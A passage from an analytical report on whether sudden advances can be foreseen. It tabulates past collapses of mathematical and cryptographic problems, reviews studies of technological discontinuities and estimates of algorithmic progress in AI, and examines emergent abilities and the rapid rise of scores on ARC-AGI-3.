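| Unique games | 24 | Weak: related conjecture proved, 2018 | Open → proved | None |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 | Clear: two large partial results, 2026 | Zeros within 3/8 of the line → on it | None |
| VP ≠ VNP | 47 | Weak: proof for shallow circuits, 2021 | Open → proved | None |
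| Linear programming | 32 | Weak: fast in practice | Exponential → polynomial | A usable successor in 1984 |
| Quantum factoring | 17 | Weak: related algorithm | Subexponential → polynomial | New encryption, decades later |
| Primality testing | About 25 | Clear: nearly polynomial method, 1983 | Nearly polynomial → polynomial | None |
| Discrete logarithms, small characteristic | 29 | Clear: faster method, four months earlier | Subexponential → quasi-polynomial | Some schemes unsafe |
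| Graph isomorphism | 32 | Weak: fast programs, expert opinion | Subexponential → quasi-polynomial | None |
| Matrix multiplication | 57 | Weak: expert opinion | Exponent 2.371 → 2.25 | None |
| Exponential time hypothesis | 27 | Weak: doubts about a stronger version | Exponential → subexponential | None |
| MD5 | 12 | Clear: collisions in its core, 1996 | 2^64 operations → about an hour | Forged certificates |
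| Rainbow | 17 | Clear: partial attack, 2020 | Smallest version broken in 53 hours | Lost its advantage over UOV |
| SIKE | 11 | Weak: attacks on variants, from 2017 | About 100 bits | Scheme abandoned |
| HAWK | Under 4 | Clear: a proved route to an attack, 2025 | 42 bits (HAWK-512) | Withdrawn before use |
| Structured lattices, quantum attack | About 16 | Weak: suspicion of the structure | Exponential → quasi-polynomial | None on current standards |

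Eleven cases had clear warnings, eleven had weak ones, and only one had none. Much of this apparent predictability comes from hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once we know that it happened. Anyone who knows how a problem fell also knows which earlier papers to look for. The Jacobian conjecture's only warning in the table is Sergey Pinchuk's 1994 counterexample to a version in which the determinant need not be constant. For decades afterwards, few people would have read that as a sign that the conjecture itself would fail.

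Problems that remained unsolved also had apparent warning signs. The 2014 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246 was a large advance towards the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but nobody proved the conjecture in the following decade. In Gasarch's third poll, 38 of 108 people thought that ordinary computers could factor numbers in polynomial time. If someone found such a method tomorrow, those answers would look like a warning. False claims of a solution are also common. Ken (2020), in *our thoughts on pnp*, counted 116 claimed solutions to P versus NP on a list last updated in 2016, including 62 claimed proofs that the two classes are equal and 49 that they are not.

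People also remember successful forecasts better than failed ones. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a reader of Aaronson's blog announced that they had won a bet that it would be solved by the end of 2027. People who lost similar bets on other problems have less reason to write in. A fair test would grade the warnings for a full list of open problems now, then later count how many problems in each grade had been solved.

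Even a clear warning gives little idea of when a problem will fall. The Riemann hypothesis fell three months after its warning, counting from Anthropic's partial result in August, while the sensitivity conjecture fell 27 years after its warning.

One reason the collapses were hard to predict is that the key tools had often existed for a long time. The attack on SIKE used a theorem from 1997, Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture used nineteenth-century linear algebra, and the unit distance counterexample used established algebraic number theory. In such cases, the date of the solution depends on when someone thinks to combine two subjects, and experts in only one of them will have trouble predicting that. AI models trained on all of these subjects may combine them more often.

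The other recurring feature is special structure, which appears in every cryptographic case except MD5. SIKE had both features. According to the attack's abstract, reproduced in *SIKE Broken* (Schneier, 2022), the attack used an imported theorem, a special property of the starting curve and the extra published information. But the table contains only collapses, so it cannot show that structured schemes fail more often than others.

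## How often do technologies jump ahead of their past trend?

AI Impacts studied how often technology advances abruptly, to help judge whether AI might improve in one large step. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The group offered bounties of $50 to $500 for examples, according to Discover. For each promising suggestion, the researchers chose something to measure and gathered historical records of it. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, they chose the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They usually extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, and counted a jump as a discontinuity if it was at least 10 years ahead of that trend, and as a large one if it was at least 100 years ahead.

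A jump counted as robust only if the earlier trend was clear. For example, two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 seem to have been more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but records from the time are so poor that the researchers may have missed intermediate machines.

| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more | 100 years or more, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
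| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |

Jumps outnumber events because one event can break several records. The large, robust jumps came from ten events of various kinds.

| Year | Event | What it improved | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
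| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | The same | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying people or weapons across the Atlantic | 351 (weapons) |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
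| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, or 0.1 percent a year. This figure averages each trend's own rate, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. Suppose one trend covers 200 years and has one jump, and another covers 5,000 years and has none. Their average rate is 0.25 percent a year, but pooling them gives one jump in 5,200 years, or about 0.02 percent a year. When AI Impacts pooled the years of all its trends, it got a lower rate of around 0.02 percent a year, largely because some trends include thousands of years of poor early data.

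Counting new data points instead of years avoids this problem. About 1.4 percent of new points were large, robust jumps, and these accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend.

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it calls its figures a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The true rate may be closer to that bound than this selection implies. The researchers followed some trends for only a short period and could have missed jumps outside it. Grace also reports that many jumps turned up where the group was not particularly looking for them, which suggests that the selection raised the count less than one might expect. Grace came to think large jumps were more common than they had seemed at the start of the project, though still not very common.

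### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

Nuclear weapons caused the largest of the robust jumps. An explosive's strength is usually measured by the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of its weight. Over about a thousand years, that number rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, and in 1945 it reached about 4,500. If the earlier rise was exponential, it doubled every 500 years, so going from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 11 more doublings, or 5,600 years. AI Impacts' trend gives about 7,000 years, and a linear trend gives about 3 million. The size of the jump is very uncertain, but it is large on any reasonable reading of the earlier data.

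This jump depends on measuring energy by weight, however. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons released more energy per dollar than ordinary explosives, though its evidence on cost is weak. The Manhattan Project, which built them, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

For a few years before 1945, physics was a much better guide to how powerful explosives could become than any past trend. Anyone who knew the masses of uranium and its fission products could calculate that fission releases millions of times more energy per kilogram than a chemical reaction.

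AI Impacts found no jump in the treatment of syphilis from penicillin, though the drug had seemed a likely source of one. Korzekwa notes in *Description vs simulated prediction* (2020) that penicillin contributed to a 90 percent fall in US syphilis deaths between 1945 and 1967, or about 10 percent a year. The steepest fall began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and no point between 1916 and 2015 was ten years ahead of the trend. Doctors already had a fairly effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet". Penicillin's main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant to take, which death counts reflect only indirectly.

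### How the metric can create a jump

A technology can jump ahead of the past trend on a metric that leaves out its early stages. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, only about six years before the fastest ocean liners averaged that speed. But aeroplanes could not compete for the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, so 16 years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes showed up in the record all at once.

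This kind of jump can be predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cover even the shortest Atlantic crossing. Someone following the speed of rockets in the early 1950s could have predicted that the record for crossing the Atlantic would jump as soon as a rocket could fly that far.

The size of the telegraph's jump depends on the length of the message. The transatlantic cable of 1858 took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts measured the time for a message of 140 characters, which made the cable look about two thousand years ahead of the past trend. The cable failed after about a month. Its replacement in 1866 was another enormous jump on the graph, but Korzekwa points out that it merely performed as well as other good cables of the period. In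 1860, asking when someone would pay for a working cable would have given a better forecast than extending the trend in earlier records.

Some kinds of metric jumped far more often than others. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as measuring features of a product, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends measured how well a product did its main job, and none had a large jump.

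A likely reason is that a builder can push one feature very far by giving up others. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could hit a city 75 miles away, but its shells were small and it was too inaccurate to hit a smaller target. Grace suggests checking whether jumps are rarer in trends that many people are trying hard to improve, but AI Impacts did not test this. The two AI trends it studied, in chess and image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more.

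### How the trend line can remove one

The number of jumps in ship size depends on both the metric and the trend we expect. If we expect linear or exponential growth, the largest Royal Navy warships had eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years in tonnage between 1637 and 1876, and six in displacement, or weight. They had none if we expect hyperbolic growth, which speeds up until the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. An example of hyperbolic growth is a size proportional to 1 ÷ (1870 − year), which doubles between 1830 and 1850, again by 1860 and again by 1865.

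The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts places it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. On the simplified curve above, a ship five times the size expected for 1858 would be due in 1867, and even an infinitely large ship could be only 12 years early. Measured in years, even a very large jump therefore looks small if it happens near a hyperbola's end date. The hyperbolic trend was also a bad forecast, because apparently nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

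The right trend may be clear only in hindsight. Korzekwa explains that before the first transatlantic flight, nobody could tell whether steamships were getting faster linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, which puts the flight about 500 years ahead of it. A forecaster at the time who assumed exponential progress would have been wrong by much less. AI Impacts mostly described what happened, partly to avoid guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have believed. But anyone using the results to forecast AI lacks the later data, just as that forecaster would have.

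Jumps often coincided with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. The method itself produces some of this overlap, since the first points on a faster trend will be ahead of the slower one. Still, a jump may be the start of faster progress rather than a single gain followed by a return to the old rate.

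### Sempere's 50 technologies

Nuño Sempere, who later set up the test on open conjectures, tried to find a base rate for jumps from a sample of technologies that weren't chosen because they had jumped. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had progressed discontinuously.

| Discontinuity | Technologies | Examples |
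|---|---|---|
| Big | 12 (24%) | Printing, aviation, transistors, nuclear weapons |
| Medium | 9 (18%) | Steam engines, glass, cryptography |
| Small | 11 (22%) | Batteries, telescopes, wind power |
| Probably none | 18 (36%) | Photography, telephones, internal combustion engines |

Sempere guessed that a third of the big cases would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump, which would be 4 in 50, or roughly 10 percent. That is less than AI Impacts' 32 percent, but the two numbers measure different things, because Sempere's is an estimate for an ordinary technology. Sempere's estimate was high compared with what others assumed. AI Impacts considers the chance of any particular discontinuity on the way to human-level AI "quite low", before considering arguments specific to AI. In a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Sempere objected that the base rate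 for big discontinuities was much higher than the 5 percent mentioned throughout the discussion.

The yearly rate of big jumps depends on the date from which the wait is counted. Sempere left out printing and counted from 1750, or from a technology's beginning if that was later, and found an average wait of 88 years before the first big jump. Including printing and counting from the earliest mention of each technology raises the average to 1,055 years. Sempere used the shorter wait, which gives about a 1 percent chance a year for technologies that ever jump. Multiplying this by the 10 percent of technologies that ever jump gives 0.1 percent a year for technologies in general, the same as AI Impacts' average.

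We can check this by also counting the years without a big jump. If the 38 technologies without a big jump had each existed for 150 years, the 11 jumps after 1750 would have occurred in about 6,700 technology-years. That is a 0.16 percent chance of a big jump per technology per year, or about 0.05 percent counting only the third of these jumps that might be large and robust. The two studies therefore roughly agree on the yearly rate, though Sempere's estimate depends heavily on one person's quick judgments.

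Sempere raised the estimate for AI to a 30 percent chance of a large, robust jump. If AI is the kind of technology that makes such jumps, the chance is about 2 percent a year. Sempere based the adjustment on forecasting experience, not a calculation, and noted that the figures might apply only while humans do the research.

### Disagreements that more data could settle

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the two studies measure different steps in finding jumps. Sempere estimated how many technologies look like strong candidates for a jump, while AI Impacts estimated how many strong candidates had one. Eight technologies appear in both studies. Sempere rated seven of them as big, and AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in three of those seven. If the same share of all 12 big cases had such jumps, that would be about five in 50 technologies, or 10 percent, which matches Sempere's guess.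 But three out of seven is consistent with a true share anywhere from 10 to 82 percent, so the overall rate could be between 2 and 20 percent.

The researcher also thought that Sempere's list might exaggerate the base rate because it mixes broad categories, such as robotics, with narrow ones, such as condoms. If a category contains 20 separate trends and each has a 2 percent chance of a jump, the category has a 33 percent chance of at least one. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 5 of 21 broad categories and 7 of 29 narrow ones, or 24 percent of each, but he could easily have missed a real difference with samples this small. A larger random sample of technologies, with numerical records for each, would help answer both questions.

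### Disagreements about what counts

How to treat possible jumps with unclear historical records depends on the purpose of the count, so better data would not settle it. Sempere counts printing as a big discontinuity and was surprised that AI Impacts does not count the fall in book prices as a robust one. Prices dropped sharply after the printing press, but they had apparently dropped by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment. AI Impacts therefore could not tell whether the second drop broke the trend. Sempere thinks this standard excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor records. A strict standard is useful for making a trustworthy list of jumps, but anyone estimating a base rate from that list has to allow for the jumps it misses.

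Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the main contributors to the AI Impacts study, raised two further questions of definition in a discussion of Sempere's estimate. One was whether a jump counts if it comes from a sudden increase in spending, as he recalled several of AI Impacts' discontinuities did. Another participant wanted to keep spending jumps separate from technological ones, because outsiders can estimate how likely a spending surge is. This participant calculated that a secret $1 trillion AI project, at a time when the largest cost about $100 million, would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend. Spending on AI was growing so fast that even this ten-thousandfold jump would not have reached the ten-year threshold.

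Kokotajlo also argued that no single metric determines whether an advance matters. A language model might follow the trend in predicting text but be far ahead of it in reasoning or writing code, and a jump in any strategically important ability could matter. If a metric has a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump each year, it has about a 1 percent chance of one within ten years. With ten independent metrics, the chance of at least one jump in that time is almost 10 percent. Abilities that depend on the same underlying model are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but counting only one metric would still understate the risk.

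## Has progress in AI algorithms been smooth or abrupt?

AI models improve when companies train them with more computation and when researchers find better methods. Researchers measure the second kind of improvement, called algorithmic progress, by how much less computation it takes each year to reach the same performance.

yearly gain = (computation needed at the start ÷ computation needed at the end)^(1 ÷ years)

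halving time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log(yearly gain)

AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet image recognition competition in 2012. By 2019, training a network to the same accuracy took 44 times less computation, according to an earlier study cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Over those seven years, methods became on average about 1.72 times as efficient each year, so the computation needed halved about every 15 months. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the original study's figure as 16 months.

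### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate for language models. Based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, it reports that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A similar study of image recognition found a halving time of 9 months, with a wider interval of 4 to 25 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

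Later estimates disagree more, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the fall in the price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match earlier ones with less training computation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applies a similar method to newer data.

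Other studies worked at smaller scales or held more factors fixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach kept the data and model size the same. Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is the broadest, covering both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the later stages of training.

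| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3× | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 12 models in one range of capability | 5× | 5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 11 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | 10× | 4 months |
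| MIRI | Catching up with known capabilities | 60× | 2 months |
| Gundlach | Methods only, at fixed data and size | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 18 months |

Catching up with a capability can take much less computation than reaching it first, because developers can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from with about 3 percent of the training computation. MIRI's figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models improve.

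*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out in February 2026 that three sources, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imply halving times of six to eight months. The rate is less certain than this agreement suggests. Ho found that the error bars on published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and gave an 80 percent chance that the true figure for all training is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Ho's own 2024 study assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made the study's growth rate up to nine times too high.

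### A few changes account for most of the gain

We can't tell from a yearly average whether methods improved steadily or in a few large steps. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without individual innovations, and found that most innovations saved less than half the computation. The savings also overlapped, so innovations that would have given a 21.7-fold gain if their effects multiplied gave only 7.9-fold together. Patel and Han also found overlap. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model recipes 3.7-fold, but together they gave only about 15-fold, not 44-fold.

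These gains are far smaller than the 22,000-fold improvement Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the difference to innovations that save more computation as models grow. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The older design, the LSTM, processes text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can use every earlier word directly.

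For both LSTMs and transformers, the avoidable part of the prediction error follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to C^(−b), where C is the training computation. If b is larger for transformers, their advantage over LSTMs grows with C. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the curves gives a 77-fold efficiency gain at the scale of training used in 2017 and a 352-fold gain at the scale used in 2023.

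The other large change was in how to divide computation between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended increasing model size faster than data. In 2022, a Google DeepMind team found that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues credit this rule with a 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023, and everything else they included besides the transformer with only a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying these two gains by the transformer's gives a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of that total and Chinchilla scaling for 16 percent.

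One abrupt change in method can therefore look like years of steady progress. Suppose a company keeps training the same kind of transformer but uses four times as much computation each year. Without any new invention, its methods would seem to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a transformer from the start of the period. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest.

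The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the comparison with 2023 extrapolates the curves to training runs many thousands of times larger. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would greatly change the 352-fold figure. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also tested whether models had begun to gain more from each increase in computation and found no significant change. But its data start in late 2022, when transformers were already standard, so this result is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes to the transformer since 2017 save about the same share of computation at every scale.

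Better data may explain much of the rest, and data seems to have improved more gradually. In 2019 a typical public dataset contained about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words), taken from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 developers were filtering the whole public web with programs trained to predict which pages would help a model. Ho adds that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by an old method becoming more effective at a larger scale.

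### AlexNet, chess, transformers and reasoning models

The AI Impacts study found no ten-year jump in image recognition or chess. In the ImageNet image recognition competition, the winning entry failed to include the right label among its top five guesses for 28.2 percent of images in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. AlexNet cut this to 16.4 percent in 2012. At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, that gain would have taken about four years, so AlexNet was roughly three years early, though two earlier competitions are hardly enough to establish a trend. The result changed the direction of the whole field.

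Ratings of ordinary chess programs rose fairly steadily before and after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In a list of the best programs from 1984 to 2018, AI Impacts found that the most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to only about four years of progress at the previous rate.

How many years of progress the transformer represents depends on the trend it is compared with. Epoch AI's 2024 study put it at almost two years. The newer estimate of a 77-fold gain at the scale of 2017 would equal about four years at the average rate in that study. But that average includes the transformer's own contribution. The other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues counted give only a 9.6-fold gain in 11 years, or 1.23 times a year, and at that rate a 77-fold gain would have taken 21 years. This would exceed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though the slower trend leaves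 out gains from better data and relies mostly on innovations from after 2017.

Few people could have measured the jump at the time. A researcher who compared the two designs on very small models would have found a gain of less than tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so nobody would discover their value without running a large experiment.

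Reasoning models are the other main candidate. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning, receives a reward if its final answer is correct, and gradually learns which ways of reasoning work. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the switch to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, which is 2.2 years of progress at a halving time of 8 months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. But they cost more to run because they produce much more text for each answer.

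On other tasks, we cannot say how much computation a new method saves, because the old method has never reached the same score. Language models without step-by-step reasoning did badly on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, however large they became. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the newest of them still did badly in March 2026. Reasoning models were the first language models to do well.

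There was warning of reasoning models in 2022, when researchers showed that language models solve harder problems if prompted to write out intermediate steps. But outsiders could not easily see how far OpenAI had taken this idea in internal projects, known as Q* and later Strawberry, before it released o1.

### How an all-or-nothing score can create a leap

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack, which they called emergent. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10^22 operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that amount. If abilities appear like this, a company could train a slightly larger model and get a dangerous ability that nobody predicted.

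In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that much of the abruptness came from the scoring. On one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a partly correct answer. When the researchers instead counted the wrong symbols in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, performance improved steadily with model size. They also made image recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more strictly.

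If a model gets each of a task's L steps right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p^L.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting 5 right | Chance of getting 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Anyone watching the first column would have had plenty of warning of the jump in the last column. If they saw only the last column, they would think the model had learned almost nothing between 50 and 80 percent and almost everything soon afterwards.

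But the strict score is often the one that matters in practice. A proof with one wrong step is invalid, and an attacker who recovers most of a key may still be unable to read a message. Gradual improvement in individual steps can therefore have an abrupt practical effect. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every ability improves smoothly. Their result is most useful to forecasters, who should track the steps as well as the finished task. However, the right steps are often easier to choose after a model has succeeded than before.

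### ARC-AGI-3

The fastest recent rise in a well-known score was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players see a grid of coloured squares and get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation kept only games that at least two of ten ordinary people could finish.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
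|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's November scores come from *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Claude's come from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

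The scoring rule exaggerates differences between weak and strong players. For each level, it divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent for that level. An unfinished level scores zero, and ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human. Later levels also count for more, so the fifth is worth five times as much as the first.

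A model that finishes only the first of five levels, and takes three times as many actions as a person, scores one-ninth of one-fifteenth, or 0.7 percent. If it finishes all five levels, it scores 11 percent at that pace and 100 percent if it matches the person's efficiency. The top models of early 2026 may therefore have been more capable than a score of 0.5 percent suggests.

The timing of the leap also depends on the scale. In percentage points, almost all of the rise came between July and September. But because scores cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent, changes near either end look small in percentage points, so statisticians often convert such scores to odds (the score divided by its distance from 100 percent). The odds rose about 17-fold between March and July and about 20-fold between July and September, so the two steps were nearly the same size, though the second took less time.

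The setup affected scores as much as the model did. The standard setup in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and its oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. These games are easier than the private ones in the table. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the same public games.

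In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further by having the same model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. Their software reached 95 percent on the public games in July, two months before Astra's result, so part of the later leap came from abilities that existing models already had but could not use in the standard setup.

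The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize uses a common setup to compare models fairly. ARC Prize's own tests show that special software can help a model with one kind of game without giving it a general ability to learn new ones. With software built by researchers who had seen a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

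Even so, Astra's rise was not just an artefact, since the score went from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra when both used a standard setup. When Astra could keep its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize calls this a "step-function change" and describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a model that understands a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Models may therefore come to understand a game abruptly, even if the skills behind that understanding improve gradually.

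Broader measures moved much less. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, put GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score, and on the public games it used 64 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. But one early tester called the model basically unusable on its release, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026).

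We can't express the leap in years of past progress, because the benchmark had no earlier results when the leap began. A high score also doesn't require a single breakthrough. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6 percent on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, using an open model on one graphics card for nine hours. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, not to any one component.

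### What jumped: the method, the spending or the public's view?

An AI model's score can leap because of more computation, without any new method. Computation for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a company used 25 times as much as it had the year before, it would fit two years of growth into one, and its new model might look like a breakthrough. Epoch AI's 2024 study attributed 60 to 95 percent of the longer-term improvement in language models to more computation and data, and 5 to 40 percent to better algorithms.

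Companies can also raise a model's score by paying for it to think longer during the test. That does not seem to explain Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. Its best run in the standard setup cost about $26,000, less than its runs at the other five levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried, apparently because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. But we can't infer the cost of training the model from the cost of the test.

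The public sees only the models that companies release or describe, so steady progress inside a company can look abrupt from outside. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and computation grows fivefold, so their combined effect grows 15-fold a year. If a company released a model every six months, the public would see a gain of about 3.9-fold with each release. If it skipped two releases, the next gain would be about 58-fold, even though its research had advanced at the same rate throughout. A company could also make a sudden discovery and release it in stages, which would make abrupt progress look steady.

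Outsiders struggle to tell these cases apart because developers often do not publish how much computation they used for training. Without that number, a better score could come from a new method, better data or more computation. The missing data also limit estimates of algorithmic progress, especially for reinforcement learning, where Ho found too little public data to calculate a trend. If training methods had advanced suddenly in 2026, the published estimates would probably not show it yet.

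## How likely is a sudden algorithmic advance in AI?

Suppose a new training method lets an AI developer, within twelve months, reach an existing capability with a tenth of the computation that the past trend predicts. If the computation needed normally falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of thirty that year.

An extra factor of ten is small compared with most of the collapses in mathematics and cryptography. At threefold a year, it equals about 2.1 years of progress. AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity is ten years of progress at once, which would require a factor of about 59,000. A factor of ten is also equivalent to 3.3 bits of security, whereas the attack on HAWK-512 removed 42 bits.

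A fair test also has to hold the amount of computation fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the 2026 methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But some methods save more computation as models grow, and part of that gain comes from the larger training run. With only 10^25 operations, the 2026 methods produce a weaker model, which the 2025 methods could match with 2.5 × 10^25. At 10^25 operations, the 2026 methods are therefore 2.5 times as efficient.

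### Ten-year estimates

The chance of a tenfold saving in the next ten years depends heavily on the reference class. The table assumes each yearly rate stays constant.

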